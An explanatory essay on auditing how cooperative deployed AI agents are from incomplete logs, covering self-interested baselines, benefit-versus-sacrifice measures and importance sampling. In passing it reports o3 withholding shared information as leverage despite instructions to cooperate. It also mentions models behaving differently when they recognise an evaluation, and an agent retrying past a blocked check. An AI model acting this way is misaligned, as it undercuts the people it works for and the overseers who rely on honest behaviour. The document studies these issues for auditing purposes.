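# Estimating how cooperative deployed AI agents are from their logs alone

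## What an auditor has when there are only logs

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions such as opening web pages, sending messages, placing orders and agreeing prices. Many of these actions affect other people. A buying agent that negotiates ten dollars off a price saves the buyer ten dollars at the seller's expense, and an agent that takes most of a shared resource leaves less for its other users. One way to measure how cooperative an agent is is to compare how others fared under its actual behaviour with how they would have fared if it had pursued only its own payoff. The logs record at least part of the actual behaviour, but an auditor has to estimate the self-interested alternative because it never happened.

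Researchers normally estimate how cooperative an agent is in a *simulator*, a model of the environment in which they can try out actions the agent did not take. Auditors of deployed agents, such as regulators, university groups or companies checking a supplier, rarely have one. They may instead get a *log*, a possibly incomplete record of the agent's inputs, actions and outcomes in deployment.

### Agents that buy and haggle

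Such agents are now consumer products. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta offers a rival called Muse, and Mastercard's Agent Pay tool lets these assistants buy from shops and pay parking tickets. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, expects agents to haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

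In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in a week-long office marketplace. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained with each other, posting listings, making counteroffers and closing deals without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

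Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one run, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65 in another. An auditor with only the log of the $38 sale would not see that the bike sold for $27 more in another run.

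The company could repeat the market because it owned the models, ran the marketplace and had recruited the participants. An outsider auditing a shopping assistant gets only one history. To simulate it, the auditor would need the shop's pricing rules, the preferences of the people on the other side and the behaviour of any agents they use, and different parties hold each of these. The firms behind an agent are often not much better placed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and finds that control over them is split among model developers, agent builders, business customers and the makers of outside tools. For example, HubSpot and the business that configures a Breeze agent jointly produce it, and neither can fully see what the other contributed. The index has no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents.

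An auditor could instead run the agent in the real market and observe it. But Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that live runs cost money and can have irreversible side effects. Or the auditor could have the agent play a textbook game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to doubt that such results carry over to deployment: the games are too simple, language models react to framing unrelated to the incentives, and they may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. An agent may also appear to cooperate because it is bad at strategy.

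That last problem remains with evidence from real deployments. The Haiku agent sold the bike for $38, $27 less than the buyer would have paid the Opus agent, but an auditor can't tell from the price whether the Haiku agent was generous or bad at bargaining.

### Policies, payoffs and games

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ after each history $h$, where the history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. The *logged policy* is the one the deployed agent followed while the log was being recorded. An action's *propensity* is its probability under the logged policy, given the history.

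A *payoff* is a number that measures how well someone did. When an agent acts for a user, its payoff is usually the user's gain. If the user would have accepted $30 for a bike and the agent sells it for $38, the payoff is $8. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, such as a single negotiation, and its *horizon* is the number of decisions in it. Liu and colleagues give the example of WebShop, an artificial online shop for testing agents. At each step, the agent reads the task and the current page, issues a text command such as a search or a click on the "buy" button, and receives the next page and a reward, until the episode ends.

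A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of such an episode with one decision-maker. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. Agents rarely see the whole state, which includes facts such as the seller's lowest acceptable price. Liu and colleagues therefore use the "partially observable" version, in which the agent receives only an observation and has to act on its history.

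A *stochastic game* extends this to several decision-makers. The main difference, according to *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011), is that the next state and each player's payoff depend on what all the players do together. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) writes agent $i$'s reward as $r^i(s, \boldsymbol{a})$, where $s$ is the state and $\boldsymbol{a}$ lists everyone's actions. An agent's *co-players* are the other agents or people whose actions affect the outcome.

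Any market with bargaining is a stochastic game. An auditor can treat it as a Markov decision process by counting the co-players as part of the environment, which makes the analysis far easier. This works only if the co-players would keep the same policies when the agent changes its own.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

For each decision, an auditor would like to know what the agent had seen, what it did, how likely it was to take that action (the propensity), its own payoff and the payoffs of everyone else affected. The auditability guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Rejected plans would be useful because they show some of the alternatives the agent considered. The list omits propensities and does not specify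 whose outcomes are included.

Users of deployed agents see much less than the law requires firms to keep, and how much they see varies a good deal between products. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in the index provide detailed action traces, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a rate limit.

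The log formats themselves have gaps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software logs, publishes a list of field names called *Gen AI*. The list covers messages to and from the model, tool calls with their arguments and results, the model's name, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. It has no field for an action's probability or anyone's payoff. The closest thing is an evaluation score, for judgements such as how relevant a response was.

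Logs may also lack the agent's inputs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* marks system instructions and input messages as "opt-in", so they may be missing unless someone turns them on, and OpenTelemetry allows tools that let users filter or shorten messages. In Project Deal, the interview answers about prices shaped each agent's system instructions, so a log without that field would lack the limits within which each agent bargained. Even a complete record of the model's inputs may not explain them. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots as carrying context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams and connecting to more than 4,000 apps, so the message that explains a purchase may be in a system the auditor cannot access.

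Logs cover actions better than the other items, but an entry for an action can still contain very little. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data. In another example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log does not record that a check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent retried with different wording, or that a human then approved it. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or found a way around the rules.

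Nian and colleagues prove that if a log format lacks a field that a machine-checkable compliance rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. Much the same is true of payoffs. If no entry includes the lowest price the seller would have taken, an auditor can't work out what the sellers gained, even with a million more sales, without adding assumptions about how sellers behave.

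Payoffs may be the hardest item to get. A log of purchases normally has the price but not what the thing was worth to the buyer. One Project Deal agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned, which an auditor could not have learned from the price. Other parties' payoffs are even harder to get, because those parties hold the information. Asking people afterwards is of limited help. Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers using the other model, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, yet participants in Anthropic's survey rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Shops' own records are another possible source, but they can be difficult to match to the agent's log, because Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

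One log may also contain several policies. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes a Dot's tasks to different underlying models, some of which need less computing power. An auditor can separate them if the log has a field for the model's name and that field is filled in.

### The log, the agent, the world

Auditors can have three kinds of access: the log alone, the log plus the ability to query the agent again, or a full simulator.

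An auditor who has only the log must estimate the agent's propensities from how often it chose each action in situations that look alike. Liu and colleagues work in this setting and treat the logged policy as unknown, because the records may come from different models, prompts or versions.

Being able to query the agent is a large improvement over having only its logs. The auditor can rerun a logged situation several hundred times and count how often the agent gives each answer. If its true propensity to give a particular answer is 0.1, then 400 repeats will usually give an estimate between 0.07 and 0.13. The auditor needs the full input and the same model under the same settings, but that model or those settings may no longer exist once the company has updated its product. The agent may also recognise the replay as a test.

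Querying the agent shows what it would do, but not how its environment would respond. Suppose that in the log the agent asked $40 for the bike, but querying shows that it would sometimes have asked $60. The log doesn't contain the buyer's answer to $60, and the agent's next move depends on that answer, so the auditor can't work out what would happen after the $60 offer.

With a simulator, an auditor can run any policy from the first step to the last, as often as needed, and record everyone's payoffs. Liu and colleagues try to build a substitute from the log by training a model to predict what the environment returns after each action and letting a new agent act inside it. But the model's information about the environment comes only from the log and the assumptions built into the model, so its predictions for actions that rarely occur in the log are extrapolations.

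### An agent that draws on a shared resource

In an invented example, an agent shares server capacity with other users and takes either a Low or a High amount in each period. The log covers 1,000 periods and, unusually, includes the other users' combined payoff.

| Action | Agent's own payoff | Others' payoff | Periods in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 2.0 | 900 |
| High | 1.4 | 1.2 | 100 |

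Taking High raises the agent's payoff by 0.4 and lowers the others' by 0.8. Over the log, the agent earned an average of 1.04 per period (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.4), and the others earned 1.92 (0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.2). The auditor wants to know what would have happened if the agent had always taken High.

In the 100 periods where High occurs, it was followed by 1.4 per period for the agent and 1.2 for the others. The same figures may well apply to High in the remaining 900 periods, but that assumes the two sets of periods were otherwise alike. The agent may have taken High at random, one time in ten, whatever the circumstances, or it may have taken High whenever the resource was plentiful and never otherwise. Both policies could produce the table above. Under the second, the log has no case of High in a period of scarcity, when it may hurt the others most. Querying the agent about a scarce period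 would distinguish the two policies, but it would not show how much harm High would have done in that period.

Always taking High may also have different effects from taking it occasionally. If the resource runs down under heavy use, or other users start taking more, the effect might appear only after a long stretch of High, and the log has no such stretch. Even if the agent chose at random, with a 0.1 probability of High in each period, 1,000 periods would contain on average about one run of three Highs (998 possible starting points × 0.1³) and almost certainly no run of ten.

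## Cooperativeness as a difference from self-interested behaviour

The server agent took High in 100 periods out of 1,000. That looks greedy next to an agent that never takes High but restrained next to one that always does, so any measure of cooperativeness needs a point of comparison. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation in a stochastic game by contrast with the outcome that a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. The comparison takes the other agents' behaviour as given and covers a chosen extent of time and space.

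Barnett's thesis abstract, printed in Princeton University's *Samuel Barnett FPO* (2024), gives the reason for this choice. A group may reach the same good outcome whether its members cooperate or their selfish choices happen to suit one another. If the server agent gained no more from High than from Low, a purely selfish agent might also choose Low, leaving the other users just as well off as a cooperative agent would.

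Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to varied behaviours in predator-prey games and in social dilemmas, which are games with the same conflict as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rules of these games are known, so researchers can compute the self-interested alternative.

### Benefit to others and own sacrifice

Here is one way to put the idea into symbols, which may differ in detail from Barnett and colleagues' own formula. Let $V_A(\pi)$ be the agent's expected payoff per period when it follows policy $\pi$, and let $V_O(\pi)$ be the expected payoff of everyone else whose interests count. Both hold the co-players' policies fixed. Write $\pi_L$ for the logged policy and $\pi^*$ for the *self-interested baseline*, the policy that makes $V_A$ as large as possible. Then:

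$$\text{benefit to others} = V_O(\pi_L) - V_O(\pi^*)$$

$$\text{own sacrifice} = V_A(\pi^*) - V_A(\pi_L)$$

Benefit to others is the closer of the two to what Barnett and colleagues describe. Own sacrifice adds what the agent gave up.

In the server example, if High would have had the same effects in every period as it had in the 100 logged ones, the baseline is to always take High, which gives the agent 1.4 per period and the other users 1.2. In the log, the agent averages 1.04 and the other users 1.92. The benefit to others is therefore 1.92 − 1.2 = 0.72 per period and the own sacrifice is 1.4 − 1.04 = 0.36, so the other users gained two units for each unit the agent gave up.

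An agent's sacrifice and its benefit to others don't have to rise together. An agent that reserved a High amount in every period but left much of it idle might earn 0.9 while the others still earned 1.2. Its sacrifice would be 0.5 and its benefit to others zero. An agent that also sometimes crashed the server might earn 0.8 and leave the others with 0.9, for a sacrifice of 0.6 and a benefit of −0.3. An auditor who measured only sacrifice would rate both agents as more cooperative than the agent in the log.

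The benefit to others can be positive or negative, but the agent's sacrifice can't be negative, because no policy earns the agent more than the one that maximises its payoff. If an auditor estimates a negative sacrifice, either the agent was lucky or the auditor used the wrong baseline.

### Solving for the baseline

Barnett and colleagues call their measure simple to compute, because it requires only the solution of a single-agent Markov decision process. The reduction works by averaging over what the co-players do. Suppose that in state $s$ they take the joint action $b$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid s)$. If the agent takes action $a$, its expected payoff and the probability of the next state $s'$ are

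$$r(s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, r_A(s,a,b), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

where $r_A$ and $T$ are the payoff and transition rules of the original game. The best policy follows by working backwards from the last period. There, the agent simply takes the action with the highest immediate payoff. In each earlier period $t$ it takes the action with the highest value of

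$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a'),$$

which is the payoff now plus the best the agent can expect afterwards.

Without this reduction, an auditor would have to work out what all the players would do if each were responding to the others, and games often have many such outcomes. The reduction assumes that co-players' behaviour is fixed, which excludes, for example, users who learn to distrust a greedy agent.

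The choice of horizon can change whether an agent appears to benefit or harm others. Suppose that each High also lowered the agent's own payoff in the next period by 0.5. An agent that cared only about the current period would still take High every time, so the logged agent's benefit to others, measured against it, would still be 0.72. But over all 1,000 periods, each High gains the agent 0.4 and then loses it 0.5, so a self-interested agent would take Low until the last period. The others would then get almost 2.0 per period, compared with 1.92 under the logged agent, so the logged agent's benefit to others would be about −0.08. Auditors should therefore fix the horizon before they see the results.

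Statisticians have well-developed methods for evaluating a known policy, such as a new rule for choosing which advertisement to show. Here the auditor must first find the policy that maximises the agent's payoff, then work out how that policy would have affected everyone else. With only a log, the auditor can only search using estimated payoffs, and a mistake in the search carries over into both the agent's payoff and the effect on others.

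The search can fail even with a perfect simulator. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which five players collect mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it, while a green one gives a reward of 2 split equally among all five players, so the eater gets only 0.4. Red looks like the selfish choice, and agents trained from scratch to maximise their own rewards ate almost only red mushrooms.

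Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was the better choice even for a purely self-interested player, so the players that did not eat them were making a mistake. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and a player who eats a green one later gets a share of the reward each time someone else eats the new ones. The training algorithm failed to learn this because that reward arrives many steps after the action. It learned to eat green only when the researchers started with one player and added the others gradually.

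An auditor who used the red-eating agents as the baseline would conclude that a green-eating agent was being kind. The green-eater would have earned more than the supposed optimum, so its own sacrifice would be negative, which would be a warning to the auditor. But if the audited agent had also missed the best policy, its sacrifice could look normal.

### Equally selfish policies

The self-interested baseline may not be unique. Suppose that each period on the server has a busy half and a quiet half, and that the agent gets 1.4 from taking a High amount in either. A purely self-interested agent then has no reason to prefer one half to the other, but the other users get 1.2 if it takes the High amount in the busy half and 1.8 if it takes it in the quiet half. The logged agent's own sacrifice is 0.36 against either baseline, but its benefit to others is 0.72 against the busy-half baseline and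 only 0.12 against the quiet-half baseline.

In such cases the benefit to others is a range. If $\Pi^*$ is the set of all policies that maximise the agent's payoff, the range runs

$$\text{from}\quad V_O(\pi_L) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi^*} V_O(\pi) \quad\text{to}\quad V_O(\pi_L) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi^*} V_O(\pi).$$

The lower end compares the agent with the most considerate of the equally selfish policies, and the upper end with the least considerate. A positive lower end is the stronger finding, because it means no purely selfish policy would have treated the others as well.

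Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause much the same problem. If a High amount paid 1.401 instead of 1.4 in the busy half, the baseline would be unique and the benefit to others would be 0.72. If it paid 1.401 only in the quiet half, the benefit would be 0.12. An auditor would probably be unable to detect a difference of 0.001 in the agent's own payoff, yet it changes the benefit by 0.6. It seems safer to compute the range of benefits over every policy whose payoff to the agent is within a small margin of the best.

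An auditor can largely avoid this problem by comparing two agents in the same circumstances. Both agents have the same baseline, so it cancels, and the difference between their benefits to others equals the difference between what the others got under each agent. Matching the circumstances is hard because two deployed agents seldom face the same co-players and tasks.

Ties also raise the question of whether an agent is cooperating when it helps others at no loss to itself. An agent that always took its High amount in the quiet half would sacrifice nothing, and its benefit to others would range from zero to 0.6. *Cooperation* (Nida-Rümelin, 2019) defines a cooperative action as choosing the dominated strategy in a situation like the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dominated strategy leaves the player worse off than some alternative whatever the others do. On this definition, cooperating always makes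 the agent worse off than it could have been, so the quiet-half agent isn't cooperating.

Counting help as cooperative only when it involves sacrifice seems too strict for agents that work alongside others. Forwarding a document to a colleague who needs it takes almost no effort, but an agent that never did this would be a poor one to work with. Auditors can account for both kinds of help by reporting benefit and sacrifice separately. For help that took no sacrifice, they would report the benefit over selfish behaviour as a range that includes zero, because some selfish agents would have helped too.

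### Incompetence that looks like generosity

Neither number depends on why the agent did what it did. If the most a seller could have got for the broken bike in Project Deal was $65, then the Haiku agent that sold it for $38 has an own sacrifice of $27 and a benefit to the buyer of $27, even if it just bargained badly. The money also belonged to the user rather than the agent, and the user might not have wanted to be generous.

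The reverse mistake can happen when an agent is willing to help but fails. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish unwilling agents from incompetent ones. Ten agents, all using the same language model, work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. Different agents hold different pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. An agent can ask for the pieces it needs, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. Each agent earns money only from the tasks it submits itself, but the researchers tell all of them to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

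The best strategy is to ask for everything that is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit at once. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, which completed between 6% and 79% as many.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sends every necessary request and the agents decide only whether to answer, so a poor result suggests that they are withholding information. In the other, the system truthfully answers every request and the agents only have to ask and submit, so a poor result suggests that they lack the ability to do the task. The figures are percentages of the simple program's output.

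| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly in the ordinary runs, for opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and submitting tasks, while o3 was good at both but didn't share. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's private thoughts, and in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

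An auditor with only the logs of the ordinary runs could easily have misjudged both models. In those runs, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. That looks like incompetence, but o3 reached 95% of the maximum once the system answered its requests. o3-mini looks willing to cooperate because it answered 95% of the requests it received, but its group reached only 17% of the maximum when the system made the requests.

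Automating the requests should have made things easier for o3-mini, but its output fell by two-thirds, so automation may have changed the model's behaviour as well as revealing it. The evidence on o3 doesn't fully separate unwillingness from incompetence either. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled its output, as one would expect if it was unwilling to share for nothing. But spelling out the best strategy, with no bonus, raised its output by 83%, so part of the problem may have been that it misread the instructions.

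The bonus also changes what sharing shows about an agent. A purely self-interested agent with no bonus is indifferent between sending a piece and keeping it, provided that the others' behaviour doesn't depend on its choice. With the bonus, it would send everything it could, so the extra sharing that the bonus produced doesn't count as cooperation by Barnett and colleagues' standard. An auditor who didn't know about the bonus would have mistaken that extra sharing for a change in o3's disposition.

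An auditor could address the problem of incompetence by comparing the agent with an equally skilled selfish one, such as the same model instructed to care only about its own payoff. If a Haiku agent told to get the best possible price also sold the bike for about $38, the low price would be evidence of weak bargaining rather than generosity. This comparison requires access to the model and a way to rerun the negotiation, and it assumes that the instruction changes the agent's aims but not its skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests going further by breaking cooperative behaviour down into capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do), and evaluating those instead.

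### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation with one party can harm another. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $6 per unit to supply. Each of 100 buyers purchases one unit from the cheaper seller, and the buyers split evenly if the prices are equal. Both sellers charge $10 and earn $200 each. If prices are in whole dollars and the rival stays at $10, an agent setting the first seller's price would maximise that seller's profit by charging $9, which would win every buyer and earn $300.

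An agent that keeps the price at $10 therefore makes an own sacrifice of $100. The rival gains $200, and the buyers together lose $100 because each pays a dollar more. The net benefit to others is $100, so the agent looks cooperative overall, although most competition authorities would object to two sellers keeping their prices up in this way.

Barnett and colleagues let the evaluator choose how far the comparison extends in space, and an auditor likewise has to decide whose payoffs to include in $V_O$. The agent is very cooperative if only the rival counts, but harmful if only the buyers count. An auditor could instead give each party's payoff an explicit weight. *What counts as defection?* does this in an alternative definition, under which a player defects by gaining while reducing society's payoff, the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs.

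If everyone's payoff is weighted equally, taking High on the server is a defection, because the agent gains 0.4 and the others lose 0.8. Undercutting the rival is not a defection, because the agent gains $100, the buyers together gain $100, and the rival loses $200, which leaves the total unchanged. If a dollar to a buyer counts even slightly more than a dollar to a seller, the lower price benefits society.

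Any weighted sum of different people's payoffs assumes that those payoffs are comparable, and choosing the weights is a political or moral judgement that can't be made from logs alone. It seems better for an auditor to report the benefit to each group separately, so that a reader who cares more about buyers than sellers can see how the buyers fared.

### Other measures of cooperativeness

Several other quantities have similar names, and an auditor could easily mistake one for another. Willis and colleagues measure the *self-interest level*, which describes a game rather than an agent. They imagine that each of $n$ players keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that player $i$ ends up with

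$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share the players can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. Suppose the server has only one other user, who faces the same choice with the same payoffs. If the agent switches from High to Low, it loses $0.4s$ and gains $0.8(1-s)$, so it prefers Low whenever $s$ is below two-thirds. This threshold would be the same whether the agent had taken High 100 or 1,000 times.

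Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents while gradually lowering $s$. In Commons Harvest, where seven players pick apples that stop growing back if a patch is stripped bare, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river before any apples will grow, it was between 0.25 and 0.29, so players have to give away about three-quarters of their rewards before cooperating is reliably in their own interest. The level could help an auditor interpret a result, since restraint is more remarkable in a game where the temptation to act selfishly is strong.

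Rubric-based scores do describe the agent, but they come from its answers to test questions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides multiple-choice items for 28 tendencies, with separate scales for cooperativeness and altruism. Cooperativeness runs from −3, for an agent that refuses to work with others even when its survival depends on it, to +3, for extreme over-cooperation. An agent at zero cooperates when joint work raises expected value and declines otherwise. In one example, two agents would do best to process 50 files each, but an over-cooperative agent might take on 90 to spare its partner and risk a crash.

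The zero point resembles the self-interested baseline, since help that serves the agent's own goal earns no credit on either scale. But an auditor can't tell from a score on this scale how much anyone gained or lost in deployment. The scale is also largely untested. One language model wrote the items and another rated them, and for cooperativeness the two agreed exactly on 62% of items and to within one level on 97%. As Romero and colleagues point out, this checks only internal consistency, because there is no ground truth.

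Influence measures quantify how one agent's actions affect what the others do next. Intended Cooperation Values, for example, estimates how much an agent's action changes its teammates' uncertainty about their own decisions and how well their preferences align. This method doesn't need anyone's payoffs, which would be an advantage when the logs lack them, but it does need the teammates' action probabilities. However, an agent can benefit others without influencing their choices. When the server agent takes Low, the other users gain 0.8 even if they don't change what they do.

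People weigh intentions as well as effects when they judge whether someone has helped. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed participants animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star in time and a blue figure moves boxes into or out of its way. Some participants judged what blue intended, others judged whether red would have succeeded without blue, and others rated how responsible blue was for the outcome. In the first experiment, responsibility ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with predictions based on intention alone, 0.68 with predictions based on the difference blue made, and 0.93 with predictions based on both. In a second experiment, the figures could anticipate each other and blue could pretend to help. The difference blue made was then a slightly better predictor than intention, at 0.86 against 0.83, and the two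 combined reached 0.92.

People may therefore give little credit to an agent that helps others a lot by accident. Wu and colleagues also compare the outcome with what would have happened if blue had not been there, whereas Barnett and colleagues compare it with what would have happened if blue had been selfish. If the other users of the server would have had 2.4 per period without the agent, then its presence reduced that by 0.48, even though they had 0.72 more than a self-interested agent would have left them. The first figure would matter to someone deciding whether to let the agent onto the server, and the second to someone judging how it behaved there.

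## Importance sampling and the choices a log contains

A log records what the others got under the agent's actual behaviour, but not what they would have got under the self-interested baseline, $V_O(\pi^*)$. *Importance sampling* estimates this value from the times the agent happened to do what the baseline would have done, counting each one several times to make up for the times it did something else. The same method estimates $V_A(\pi^*)$, which the auditor needs to calculate own sacrifice.

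### Reweighting one decision

Suppose first that each episode is a single decision. A history $h$ arises with probability $p(h)$, and after action $a$ the others get an average payoff of $m(h,a)$. Under the baseline they would get

$$V_O(\pi^*) = \sum_h p(h) \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid h)\, m(h,a).$$

Multiplying and dividing by the propensity $\pi_L(a \mid h)$ changes nothing:

$$V_O(\pi^*) = \sum_h p(h) \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid h)\, \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_L(a \mid h)}\, m(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_L[w\,y].$$

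Here $y$ is the others' payoff, $w = \pi^*(a \mid h)/\pi_L(a \mid h)$ is the *importance weight*, and $\mathbb{E}_L$ is an average over what happens under the logged policy. The log is a sample of what happens under that policy, so the estimate is the average of $w_i y_i$ over its $n$ entries. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the same derivation for search engines and advertising, where the method is usually called inverse propensity scoring.

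These two lines also prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many logs. The proof makes three assumptions. First, the auditor knows the propensities. Second, every action the baseline would take had some chance of appearing in the log, which is called *overlap*. Without it, the estimate would require dividing by zero. Third, an action has the same average effect whichever policy chose it. This fails if there is a *confounder*, something missing from the log that influenced both the action and the outcome.

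Suppose the server agent took High at random with probability 0.1. The baseline always takes High, so each High gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each Low gets 0/0.9 = 0. With 100 Highs in 1,000 periods, the estimate of the others' payoff is 100 × 10 × 1.2 / 1,000 = 1.2, and the benefit to others is 0.72, as before.

The number of Highs in the log has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so there could easily have been 90 or 110. Each High adds 0.012 to the estimate, which gives a standard error of about 0.11. The standard error for the benefit to others is 0.12, because extra Highs also lower the average the others actually got. A 95% interval for the benefit runs from about 0.48 to 0.96, so the auditor can be confident that this agent helped the others, but not about how much.

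The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the usual formula:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the server this is (100 × 10)² / (100 × 10²) = 100. The 900 periods of Low contribute nothing to the estimate for High.

### From one decision to a sequence

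Most agents make several decisions in an episode. If $o_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$ and $y_t$ the payoff that follows, the probability of a whole episode $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(o_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(y_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The $P$ terms describe everything outside the agent, such as a shop's pricing rules, the load on a server and the replies of co-players. The auditor knows none of them. But they are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

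$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{p_{\pi^*}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_L}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_L(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

This cancellation is why importance sampling needs no simulator. The estimate, which Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) write out in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, is the average of $\rho(\tau)$ times the episode's total payoff $G(\tau)$. It is unbiased because

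$$\sum_\tau p_{\pi_L}(\tau)\, \frac{p_{\pi^*}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_L}(\tau)}\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi^*}(\tau)\, G(\tau).$$

The method allows for co-players who react to the agent's actions within an episode, but like the baseline, it assumes their policies are fixed.

The weights multiply across periods, which makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the server log consists of 1,000 episodes of five periods each. An episode of five Highs has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so its weight is 100,000 and the auditor should expect 0.01 such episodes in the log. About 99 logs out of 100 contain none and give an estimate of zero. The remaining one usually contains a single such episode and gives an estimate of 100,000 × 6 / 1,000 = 600. The true value is 6 (five periods at 1.2 each). The estimate is correct on average, but no single log gives an estimate close to 6.

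An auditor who is also searching for the baseline will tend to pick whichever rare sequence turned up by luck. The search looks for the policy with the highest estimate, and a rare sequence that occurs just once gets a very large estimated payoff for the agent.

### Lower variance and what it costs

One improvement costs nothing in bias. A payoff in period 2 can't depend on what the agent does in period 5, so it needs only the weights up to period 2. The per-step estimator is

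$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\prod_{k=1}^{t} w_{i,k}\right) y_{i,t}.$$

Of the 1,000 five-period episodes, about 100 begin with one High, ten with two in a row and one with three. The auditor gets a decent estimate for the first period, a rough one for the second and almost no information about the rest.

The auditor could go further and weight each payoff by the ratio for its own period alone. The log has 5,000 periods and about 500 Highs, so the estimate would be precise. However, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, in the context of training language models, that these weights correct the action taken at each logged history, but the histories still come from the old policy. On the server, the auditor would learn what one High does after a mostly Low past. If heavy use runs the resource down, that understates the harm from a policy of constant High.

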